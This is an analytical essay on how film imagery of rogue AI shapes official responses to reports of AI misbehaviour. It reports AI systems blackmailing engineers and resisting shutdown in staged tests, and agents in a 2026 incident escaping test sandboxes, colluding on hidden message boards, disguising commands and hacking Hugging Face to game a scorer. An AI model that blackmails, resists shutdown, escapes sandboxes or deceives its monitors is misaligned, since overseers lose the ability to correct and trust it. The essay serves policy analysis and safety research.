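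An official who remembered only that the drone story was false might therefore dismiss a sound concern along with it, and the same could happen with the chatbot story. In his post about the chatbots, Batra wrote that agents trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward." The chatbots' reward left out good English and the drone's left out obedience to the operator, which is the same technical problem with very different consequences.

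### Crying wolf about tornadoes

The idea that false alarms make people ignore true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, comes from the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because about three in four American warnings are false alarms. Forecasters call the share of warnings not followed by a tornado the false alarm ratio.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. Deaths are hard to misreport, so this is strong evidence that people fared worse in areas with higher ratios. It is weaker evidence about why,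 because the casualty figures don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done, finishing each round of interviews within a month of the event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action (p = .003). By a rough calculation from their results, a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18 percent. They believed this was the first direct statistical evidence of such a link and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. Almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the forecaster James Spann says he had "no doubt" that a high ratio killed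 people in 2011.

Other research found little or no effect. Trainor and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no harm from false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared survey answers from 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States with official records. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. The study may have missed a modest effect because few respondents lived in places with reliable warnings. The average false alarm ratio was about 87 percent, and roughly 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false.

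Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect them. Their answers were mixed.

| After a false alarm, the respondent would be more likely to | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Listen to future warnings and follow directions | 58% |
| Seek more information before deciding whether to act | 55% |
| Prepare for the next warning | 50% |
| Be critical of future warnings | 44% |
| Second-guess future warnings | 38% |

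These are people's predictions about their own behavior, and they may like to think of themselves as sensible. But the predictions suggest that one person can become both more critical and more attentive. Someone with minutes to reach a shelter may die while looking for more information, but an official who receives a report that an AI has escaped usually should look for more, so it would be good if an earlier false story led them to ask for the logs.

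Both surveys found that people were largely unaware of how often the warnings were wrong. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated, on average, that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, less than half the true figure. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. If people fail to notice false alarms in their own county, many officials may never have noticed that a story about chatbots was wrong.

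The research supports a limited version of the cry-wolf effect. Repeated false alarms sometimes weaken people's response, but even the studies that found this effect did not find that people stopped responding altogether. Tornado warnings also come repeatedly from one weather service, whereas the two AI stories came from different sources six years apart. The Sun's mistake about Facebook is a reason to distrust that newspaper, but a poor reason to distrust a company that reports a break-in by its own software. The drone story could do more damage to later reports from the armed forces, because it began with an Air Force colonel and a respected professional society.

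### The false claim and the film picture

The clearest evidence of lasting damage would be an official citing the chatbots or the drone as a reason to doubt a true report. Whether any official has done so is an open question. Scholars do still cite the chatbots. *If software is narrative*, a paper on the early chatbot ELIZA and the competing stories that grew up around it, opens with the 2017 coverage. But the paper studies how people talk about software, so its use of the case doesn't show that anyone has used it to dismiss a report.

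Even if an official cited one of these stories when dismissing a later report, the reason for the dismissal would be uncertain, because both stories combined a false claim with film imagery. An official who said "we heard all this about Facebook's robots" might be objecting to the error, the Skynet comparison, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need to know how officials respond after a false report without film imagery and after a true report with it.

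The two cases suggest that the false claims were a bigger problem than the film imagery. The headline about panicking engineers was false and did not mention a film. If Robinson and Bridgewater had chosen a duller heading, readers would still have read about a test that never happened, and Hamilton would still have had to correct it. Batra and Lewis complained mainly that journalists had misdescribed their work. The surveys of the public also found little sign that film imagery alone makes people discount a warning.

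Science-fiction imagery may have helped the stories spread. *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, noted that the excerpt headed "Is Skynet here already?" was the one attracting attention. However, a story about a drone killing its operator would probably have attracted attention under any heading.

A shared label could also do harm later by making separate reports seem like one series. The chatbots and the drone had little in common, and neither had any connection with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. If journalists call all three "Skynet," a busy official may remember them as the same warning from the same people, who have been wrong twice. The film imagery would then make a true report less credible, even if nobody found the imagery silly, by associating the report with other people's mistakes.

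## Laboratory reports of blackmail and resistance to shutdown, 2025

Colonel Hamilton's drone attacked its operator only in a thought experiment. In 2025 an AI developer and an outside research group tested whether real models would act against the people in charge when those people obstructed their task. Some models did. Unlike the stories about the drone and Facebook's chatbots, these reports were true, but the researchers had staged the situations. The staging was a better reason for an official to doubt the reports than their resemblance to a film.

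### What the researchers tested

Anthropic published the first blackmail result in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Willison quotes the main passage. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system did not share them.

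Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The card said that the model generally preferred ethical means when they were available. The 84 percent is therefore the rate in a situation built to produce blackmail, and nobody can infer from it how often an assistant in an ordinary office would resort to blackmail.

In June Anthropic reported similar tests of 16 models from several developers. The blackmail rate was 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1, according to Fortune (2025). In a more extreme version, the models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models that way. The behavior was unlikely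 to be peculiar to Claude, since other developers' models had similar rates, but all the models faced the same carefully written story.

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, studied shutdown in a plainer setting. A model worked through a list of math problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. Some models disabled the script and carried on. The first results below are from TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. The later ones are from *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), which summarizes a larger Palisade study of 13 models.

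| What the researchers told the model | How often it resisted |
|---|---|
| First tests: allow the shutdown | codex-mini 12%, o3 7%, o4-mini 1%; Claude, Gemini and Grok models 0% |
| First tests: nothing about allowing it | o3 79% |
| Later tests: nothing about allowing it | o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 between 88% and 95% |
| Later tests: comply with the shutdown | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Later tests: comply even if it interrupts the task | Grok 4 67% |
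| Later tests: compliance overrides every other instruction | Grok 4 2% |

The wording of the instructions made a very large difference to the results. Even so, Palisade's tests are closer to an escape report than the blackmail tests are. The engineer with the affair in the blackmail tests was fictional, but the models in Palisade's tests really did interfere with a shutdown script, occasionally after the researchers had told them to let it run.

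### Chimpanzees, desserts and actors

The most detailed criticism came from twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their July 2025 paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Excited researchers had collected many anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and the field soon lost its funding.

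Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdote in a famous story about GPT-4. The model had supposedly hired a worker on TaskRabbit and persuaded him to solve a CAPTCHA by falsely claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also criticized the blackmail study because, according to its own supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. In their view, the study shows that models can produce blackmail but reveals little about how likely models are to do so in less contrived conditions.

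They pointed out that a model in the shutdown tests that is ordered both to finish a task and to switch itself off has contradictory instructions, and may waver between them. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better would presumably waver too, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. This is a good argument about the cause of the behavior, but it leaves out the consequences. A model that wavers over a shutdown order may still be running when somebody badly needs it to stop.

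An experiment at Google DeepMind supports the suspicion that the models were confused. Thorstad reports that when researchers there told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. If the models had wanted to survive, as Skynet does, this explanation should have made them resist harder.

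Thorstad adds that the math test was a single task involving no serious harm, and that the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4. His last point holds only when the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in the great majority of runs.

Finally, the British researchers objected to language that credits models with motives. The blackmail study described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals." Summerfield and colleagues answered that a language model can play many parts, like an actor, and that someone who plays a gangster convincingly is no more likely to attack anyone after the show. The comparison works for a chatbot that writes a menacing speech, but less well for an agent with an email account, which can actually send a threat.

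Nobody involved in the dispute claimed that the scenarios were natural. The defenders' position is summed up in the title of a LessWrong post, *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*. An earlier study, in which a model traded on inside information and hid this from its manager, described its result as an "existence proof", and the blackmail tests can reasonably be read the same way. One staged case can show that a model is able to do something, but estimating how often it will do so takes many ordinary cases. Much of the trouble comes from people who quote a figure like 84 percent as if it were an estimate of how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

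Summerfield and colleagues also observed that the press often reported claims of scheming with references to "SkyNet", the AI in the Terminator films, and concluded that this made careful research even more important. They said that they were not dismissing the danger and wanted better evidence because they took it seriously. The imagery seems to have given these government scientists one more reason to demand rigor. This falls well short of showing that it led them to discount the reports, since their objections to the tests would be equally valid without it.

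### Models that have read the stories

Fiction may also have influenced the models. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training text includes many stories about machines that rebel. A skeptic can therefore argue that the model in the blackmail test was continuing a familiar plot. The Next Web (2026) called this "on one reading, the simplest possible explanation", because it doesn't require the model to have goals of its own.

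Anthropic's researchers came to a similar view in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that the blackmail was largely due to a gap in the safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had absorbed from the text it was first trained on. They also considered whether the training in good behavior, or some other part of the training, had encouraged the blackmail by accident. The safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools, so it had not covered anything like a test that put the model in charge of an email account. They think the model took the prompt for the beginning of "a dramatic story" and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.

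Two findings support this. In a related test that gave the AI a chance to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often under its own name, and more often when the scenario gave it another name. The researchers then further trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

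Fiction can evidently change how a model behaves. It is much less certain that films or novels caused the original blackmail, because the stories Kutasov and colleagues used could have counteracted a habit the model had picked up elsewhere. They did not train a model on text without rebellious machines, which would test this directly. They wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they were unsure which features of their stories had helped.

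Another possible source of the blackmail is text about people. Summerfield and colleagues note that the training text is full of human beings who deceive one another and scheme for power. Threatening to expose an affair seems closer to that behavior than to science fiction's best-known examples, since Skynet launches missiles and HAL kills astronauts, but neither blackmails anyone.

In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed "the original source" of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. That could include serious essays on the dangers of AI as well as stories. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), made the claim firmer and narrowed it to fiction.

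Even if the explanation is correct, the behavior is still harmful, because a person who receives a threat is no better off if the sender was imitating a character. But the explanation would change estimates of when trouble will occur. An agent that sorts invoices all day encounters few dramatic cues, so an official might reasonably expect blackmail to be rare. However, real companies do replace their software, and their email does contain secrets, so an agent could encounter the same situation at work without anyone staging it. The finding about names is also a reason for concern, because businesses often give their own names to assistants that run on another company's model.

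If the cause is in the training text, developers can at least work on it, and Anthropic's newer models do much better on these tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero on blackmail. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them. Opus 4.5 did not have that training, so its score is more informative, though it may have seen descriptions of the test, which was famous by then. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in scenarios they have not tried.

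Other researchers did find new failures. Aengus Lynch, who had led the June 2025 study, worked with colleagues at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a follow-up covering models from six developers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which one model secretly spoiled an experiment it had objected to and reported that the run had succeeded, while another helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. With the sort of caution the British critics had asked for, the researchers warn that they deliberately searched for failures, so the failure rates they found are a poor guide to which model is safest.

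### How American officials used the tests

Members of Congress took up the blackmail tests within about a month. At a hearing on AI on June 25, 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025, hearing transcript). He said that it showed humanity fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" and that such a nightmare should be a wake-up call for Congress. He was working on a bill to require that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, follow human values and obey the law. He said that neither American nor Chinese systems should be released until people know they are safe.

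Krishnamoorthi questioned a witness, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about the lethal version of the company's test, which it had published the week before. He asked Clark to confirm that an AI called Alex, given the chance to let a man called Kyle die, "chose to save itself". Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models into extreme scenarios, where they sometimes take actions that the company then has to study. Krishnamoorthi ended his questioning by asking whether that meant yes, and Clark said it did.

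Clark had already told the committee in his opening statement that the blackmail came from "an extreme experimental situation" and was not yet something people saw in the real world. He wanted the government to build up its capacity to test models for such risks. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, wanted a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

According to Peter Wildeford, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, also asked about the blackmail test. Wildeford, whose account of the hearing appears in thezvi's newsletter *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was struck that Krishnamoorthi had presented a machine uprising as something that could literally happen. He called the hearing the most serious discussion of general AI that Congress had held.

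Under the discounting claim, the clip should have made the subject harder to raise, but it did not stop members of both parties from questioning a developer about a real test. The recognition claim gets only modest support. Krishnamoorthi picked the clip himself, presumably because he was already worried, and its effect on his colleagues is unknown. There was also some misdirection. Immediately after describing an AI that nobody controls, he warned of China's push to dominate the technology, which would "surveil and suppress us". The film is about a machine that obeys nobody, which is a different danger from one that obeys Beijing.

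About a year after the tests, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dismissed them in response to Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud. Atkins had said that every model "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". This described the blackmail test poorly, because the researchers had given the model the emails. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Sacks said that the researchers had revised their prompt "over 200 times" to get a headline and had left blackmail as "really the only logical result". He called the study irresponsible and said that the model was following a form of instruction, not scheming.

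Most of Sacks's argument overlaps with what the British scientists had argued and with what Anthropic had conceded. He went further than the evidence in treating the blackmail as obedience, since the instructions pushed the model to protect its goals but did not tell it to threaten anyone. None of his reasons, as Fox Business reports them, concerned films. An official can dismiss a laboratory report without calling it science fiction, by saying accurately that somebody made up the situation.

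Sacks also said that nobody had seen such behavior "in the wild". Lynch and colleagues describe a case that comes close. After a volunteer who helps maintain widely used software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. The agent was not trying to avoid a shutdown, and it attacked him openly instead of threatening to, so Sacks may have been right about blackmail in the narrow sense. But the target was a real person, and no researcher had scripted the incident. The same was true of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which took place on real systems.

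## "Skynet Day": OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test, as the blackmail and shutdown results did, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. No earlier case combined a true escape report with so much film imagery. Officials in Washington and London responded in dated letters, bills and statements, so readers can check whether the officials hesitated and what they thought the problem was.

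### From the break-in to the nickname

Hugging Face went public first, disclosing on July 16, 2026, an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system," according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* It did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives the fullest dates. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11 and turned back to OpenAI's own network on July 13. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on July 19. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident," under a headline about the two companies becoming partners.

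The Associated Press (AP) article about "Skynet Day," July 22, appeared in Fortune four days later. By then President Trump's technology adviser had received a briefing and members of the House of Representatives had proposed two bills. The article came too late to prompt the briefing or the bills, although some of the people involved may have heard the nickname.

Between July 16 and July 21, the public had a plain technical report from Hugging Face that named no culprit. The rush of official statements began after OpenAI's admission. This sequence does not show that a plain report gets little attention until somebody mentions Skynet, because the admission and the nickname came only a day apart. Hugging Face's first report also did not describe an escape, since a human attacker could have sent the agents.

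### What the agents were after

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could break into software. In each task, a model has to exploit a flawed program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag, which is meant to prove success. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and it ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no known solution, but the agents rarely gave up. They found flaws in a service that many sandboxes shared, and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

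Agents had been doing this in training since May, and one OpenAI team saw some of it late that month. In early July the agents' heavy use of the shared service caused an outage. The people who handled it did not know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, but the agents had a new message board by July 8.

OpenAI then let two outside groups study the agents' records: METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) summarized their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks.

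The agents already had the flags when they attacked Hugging Face, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them for obtaining a flag by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR (2026), quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, described the attack as "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer." OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how a model had found its flag, so the effort did not raise the agents' scores.

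Earlier accounts, including OpenAI's first announcement, described the models as stealing an answer key. That description was incomplete, though some agents did seek solutions to particular tasks.

Some of the details resemble science fiction. Agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective." They recruited "sacrificial" agents, which ended their own runs to find out how the scorer behaved. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents ran one command but made it look as though they had run another, though the examples METR and Redwood saw were trials that were easy to notice. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. The swarm was also badly organized. One agent complained on the board that others were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause.

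The independent report has a narrow scope. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, although the message boards dated from May and the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

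For those weeks the event was more than an agent leaving its sandbox, because OpenAI also failed for a time to correct its own system. It tried to fix the shared service, but the agents were back almost immediately. The company failed largely because it did not know what was going on, and once it knew, it stopped the test runs and locked the main model away. Skynet's operators, by contrast, know what they are facing but can't switch it off.

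### Seven outlets and the film

The AP's article, which WTOP also ran, used film imagery most elaborately. Six other accounts show the range: the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*; The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), a digest of other publications; two from conservative outlets, The Western Journal's *Concerns Mount as Powerful AI Model Commits Autonomous Hack* and the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026); SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), from the technology trade press; and an article by the German broadcaster DW.

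| Outlet | Film imagery or talk of science fiction | How it separated the event from fiction |
|---|---|---|
| AP, in WTOP | "Skynet Day" in the headline; Skynet throughout; also *Aliens*, *Jurassic Park* and HAL | States that the films' Skynet "is not at hand" and retells their plot |
| Los Angeles Times | Hollywood scriptwriters in the second paragraph | Makes no comparison, but explains that the programs follow goals set by people |
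| The Week | "Something out of a sci-fi film," quoted from The Economist in the first sentence | Quotes TechCrunch on a "very human mistake" in the sandbox |
| The Western Journal | "Science fiction appeared to become reality" in the first sentence | Quotes a retired officer who says the danger is real and not about "monsters" |
| Washington Examiner | None | Not needed |
| SiliconANGLE | "Hollywood science fiction" in the second paragraph | Does not |
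| DW | None in its summary of the break-in | Not needed |

Most of these writers opened with science fiction and then dropped it. None gave it as a reason to doubt that the break-in had happened. Seven articles chosen for variety cannot show how common the imagery was, but they do show that a reader could follow the news closely and see little mention of the Terminator.

The AP article gives the hour at which Skynet becomes self-aware and the number of people it kills. It covers the real break-in in a few sentences and never explains what the models were trying to get from Hugging Face. It then moves to Israel's use of AI to suggest targets in Gaza and to General Selva's "Terminator conundrum," so the article is in large part about weapons rather than a software agent. The misdirection claim predicts this shift in readers' attention, but here the writers had already made it for them. The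 trade publication SecurityWeek ran the same article, although its readers were better placed than most to find out what had happened.

"Rogue" was more common than "Skynet." It was in the headlines of the Los Angeles Times, The Week and SiliconANGLE, and DW wrote that the agent "went rogue." Officials used the word too. It suggests that the agent has a will of its own, but doesn't refer to a film.

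### What officials said and when

On July 22 the White House, the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency did not respond to the Washington Examiner's questions. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the news "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory safety testing. A day later a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. Reuters used the word "rogue" in the headline of its report, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), but did not attribute it to the White House.

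The bill in that headline was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23. Six other representatives proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had spoken to OpenAI employees and said the incident showed the need for "secure testing with government agencies engaged."

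Congressman Ted Lieu's office announced the Kill Switch Act in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which called the danger "no longer theoretical" because an OpenAI model "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face." The announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI had named two models, and Greenblatt later estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The announcement did not mention any film.

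Britain's new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the breach carried "material national security risks." The newsletter Information Matters, in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*, complained that this was the only official response and that neither the National Cyber Security Centre nor the AI Security Institute had published anything. On September 4 a parliamentary committee asked Narayan what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework. Its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described agents that had "escaped the test limits" and communicated through an unsanctioned message board. By then ministers were considering a legal requirement to test models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The British response was slower than the American one, but Narayan and the committee treated the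 report as true.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states used the language of computer crime when they wrote to OpenAI on August 4 about "a multi-day hacking intrusion." On August 10, Representative Casar asked the company for the agents' logs. OpenAI answered without providing them. In a published reply, Casar called the answer "insufficient" and listed errors including "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

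The harshest letters came on September 9, two weeks after OpenAI and METR published their reports. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote of his "serious alarm" that the agents had hijacked public websites "to coordinate rogue operations" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation the same day. He cited "new, disturbing evidence" and called OpenAI "reckless," according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He wanted the company's internal communications and technical records by October 1, and told Altman that Americans deserved to know about "AI models going rogue," CyberScoop reported.

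Hawley's concerns went beyond the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes him as saying that more experts were warning about the "existential risks of AI." The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* links the timing to a warning that week from a former Anthropic researcher that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The investigation therefore followed both new facts about the agents and new public alarm about AI in general, and either might have been enough to prompt it.

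### Whether the film helped or hurt

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a presidential adviser was following the case and two bipartisan groups in the House had written bills. By September, senators from both parties were asking questions. This contradicts the strong form of the discounting claim, under which officials would have set the report aside or waited for the jokes to die down.

A weaker form of the claim could still be true. The Skynet comparison may have made the report somewhat less credible, and the evidence may have made up for it. The imagery arrived together with OpenAI's own admission, a named victim and a forensic investigation. The Air Force colonel who told the drone story withdrew it within days, whereas OpenAI, which had the most to lose, confirmed this one and then added worse details, so officials had little reason to doubt it. The record is also biased toward people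 who spoke, because an official who laughed at the report, or believed it and kept quiet for fear of sounding alarmist, would have left no letter.

The recognition claim predicts that officials would ask for a briefing, the logs or a means of shutdown, and between them they asked for all three. But the film doesn't seem to have given them the idea. The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out. That was three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, so neither the incident nor "Skynet Day" can have prompted the drafting. Before OpenAI's announcement, Warner had also proposed government testing of powerful models, so both men were using the incident to argue for something they already wanted.

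In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) writes that he has a computer science degree and has been experimenting with agents. When he had an agent pitch an article to a newspaper, he gave it a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with his real one. He explains the break-in by comparing the agents to his son. If he sends his son for milk with four dollars and the price has risen to five, the boy comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank. Lieu thinks an agent fixed on its goal lacks that common sense. His comparison describes what the agents did better than Skynet does, because it is about going too far to finish an errand.

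The timing of the responses gives some support to the idea that the imagery made little difference. The Skynet articles appeared in July, but the most severe official letters date from September, after OpenAI and METR had described the message boards and the number of agents. In August, Lieu also cited similar incidents at other companies, and the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) reproduced a CNBC report in which he said continuing hacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent.

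### A kill switch that exempts tests

The text of the US AI Kill Switch Act is less cinematic than its name, which suggests a response to *The Terminator*. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explained that the bill would not create "a single button in a government building." Developers would have to be able to restrict a model, reduce its computing power or shut it down, and in an emergency the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, in proportion to the danger. Grounds for an order include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct.

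The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders. The agents at Hugging Face started inside a structured test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that its sponsors cite as the reason to pass it.

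According to the misdirection claim, officials who have the film in mind will regulate the wrong thing and leave test environments as they were. On its face the bill does leave test environments alone, but the film is a poor explanation for that. The sponsors had a draft before they knew about the breach, and they had a practical reason to exempt tests, because developers have to provoke dangerous behavior to measure it and would otherwise be reporting it constantly. Kill switches were also part of ordinary engineering long before Skynet, and Lieu's examples of them come from factories, subways and jet skis.

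A switch also helps only if its operators know they need to use it. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was not monitoring its models closely enough to be able to "pull the plug." The agents had been using message boards for two months before an alert led OpenAI to examine everything they were doing. The bill's rules on reporting incidents and preserving records might help investigators afterwards, but they would not have made OpenAI notice sooner.

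Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected for other reasons in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He accepted that the breach raised legitimate security concerns, but thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expected companies to do the minimum it required instead of competing to be safer. The article called the bill a possible "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident," but the draft's date contradicts this.

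In late November the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects had improved in one way, because House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18 and were about to take control of the House. Lieu, who told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that the bill was "a common sense idea," wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

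### The charge of marketing

None of these officials called the incident hype. Those who did were mostly researchers, security specialists and members of the public, though the security specialists generally thought the break-in was serious.

Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing." But *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that she thought the announcement underplayed the matter. Hutchins made a similar complaint, joking that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team. He thought the headlines had missed the real story, OpenAI's recklessness. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at the software company Box, found the "PR spin" too clean. She wrote that OpenAI got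 to show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face got to promote its open approach to safety. SiliconANGLE reported a suspicion that OpenAI wanted attention because its rival Anthropic was getting so much for its Mythos model.

Johannes Klingebiel, who works at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that AI companies gain from "science fiction" vibes when they describe their products as autonomous, and that talk of a model going rogue lets a company avoid admitting that it botched an experiment. This suggests that people can discount a report without finding it ridiculous. An official who hears a company's news described like a film plot may suspect a sales pitch, and a company that sells AI does have a motive to make it sound powerful.

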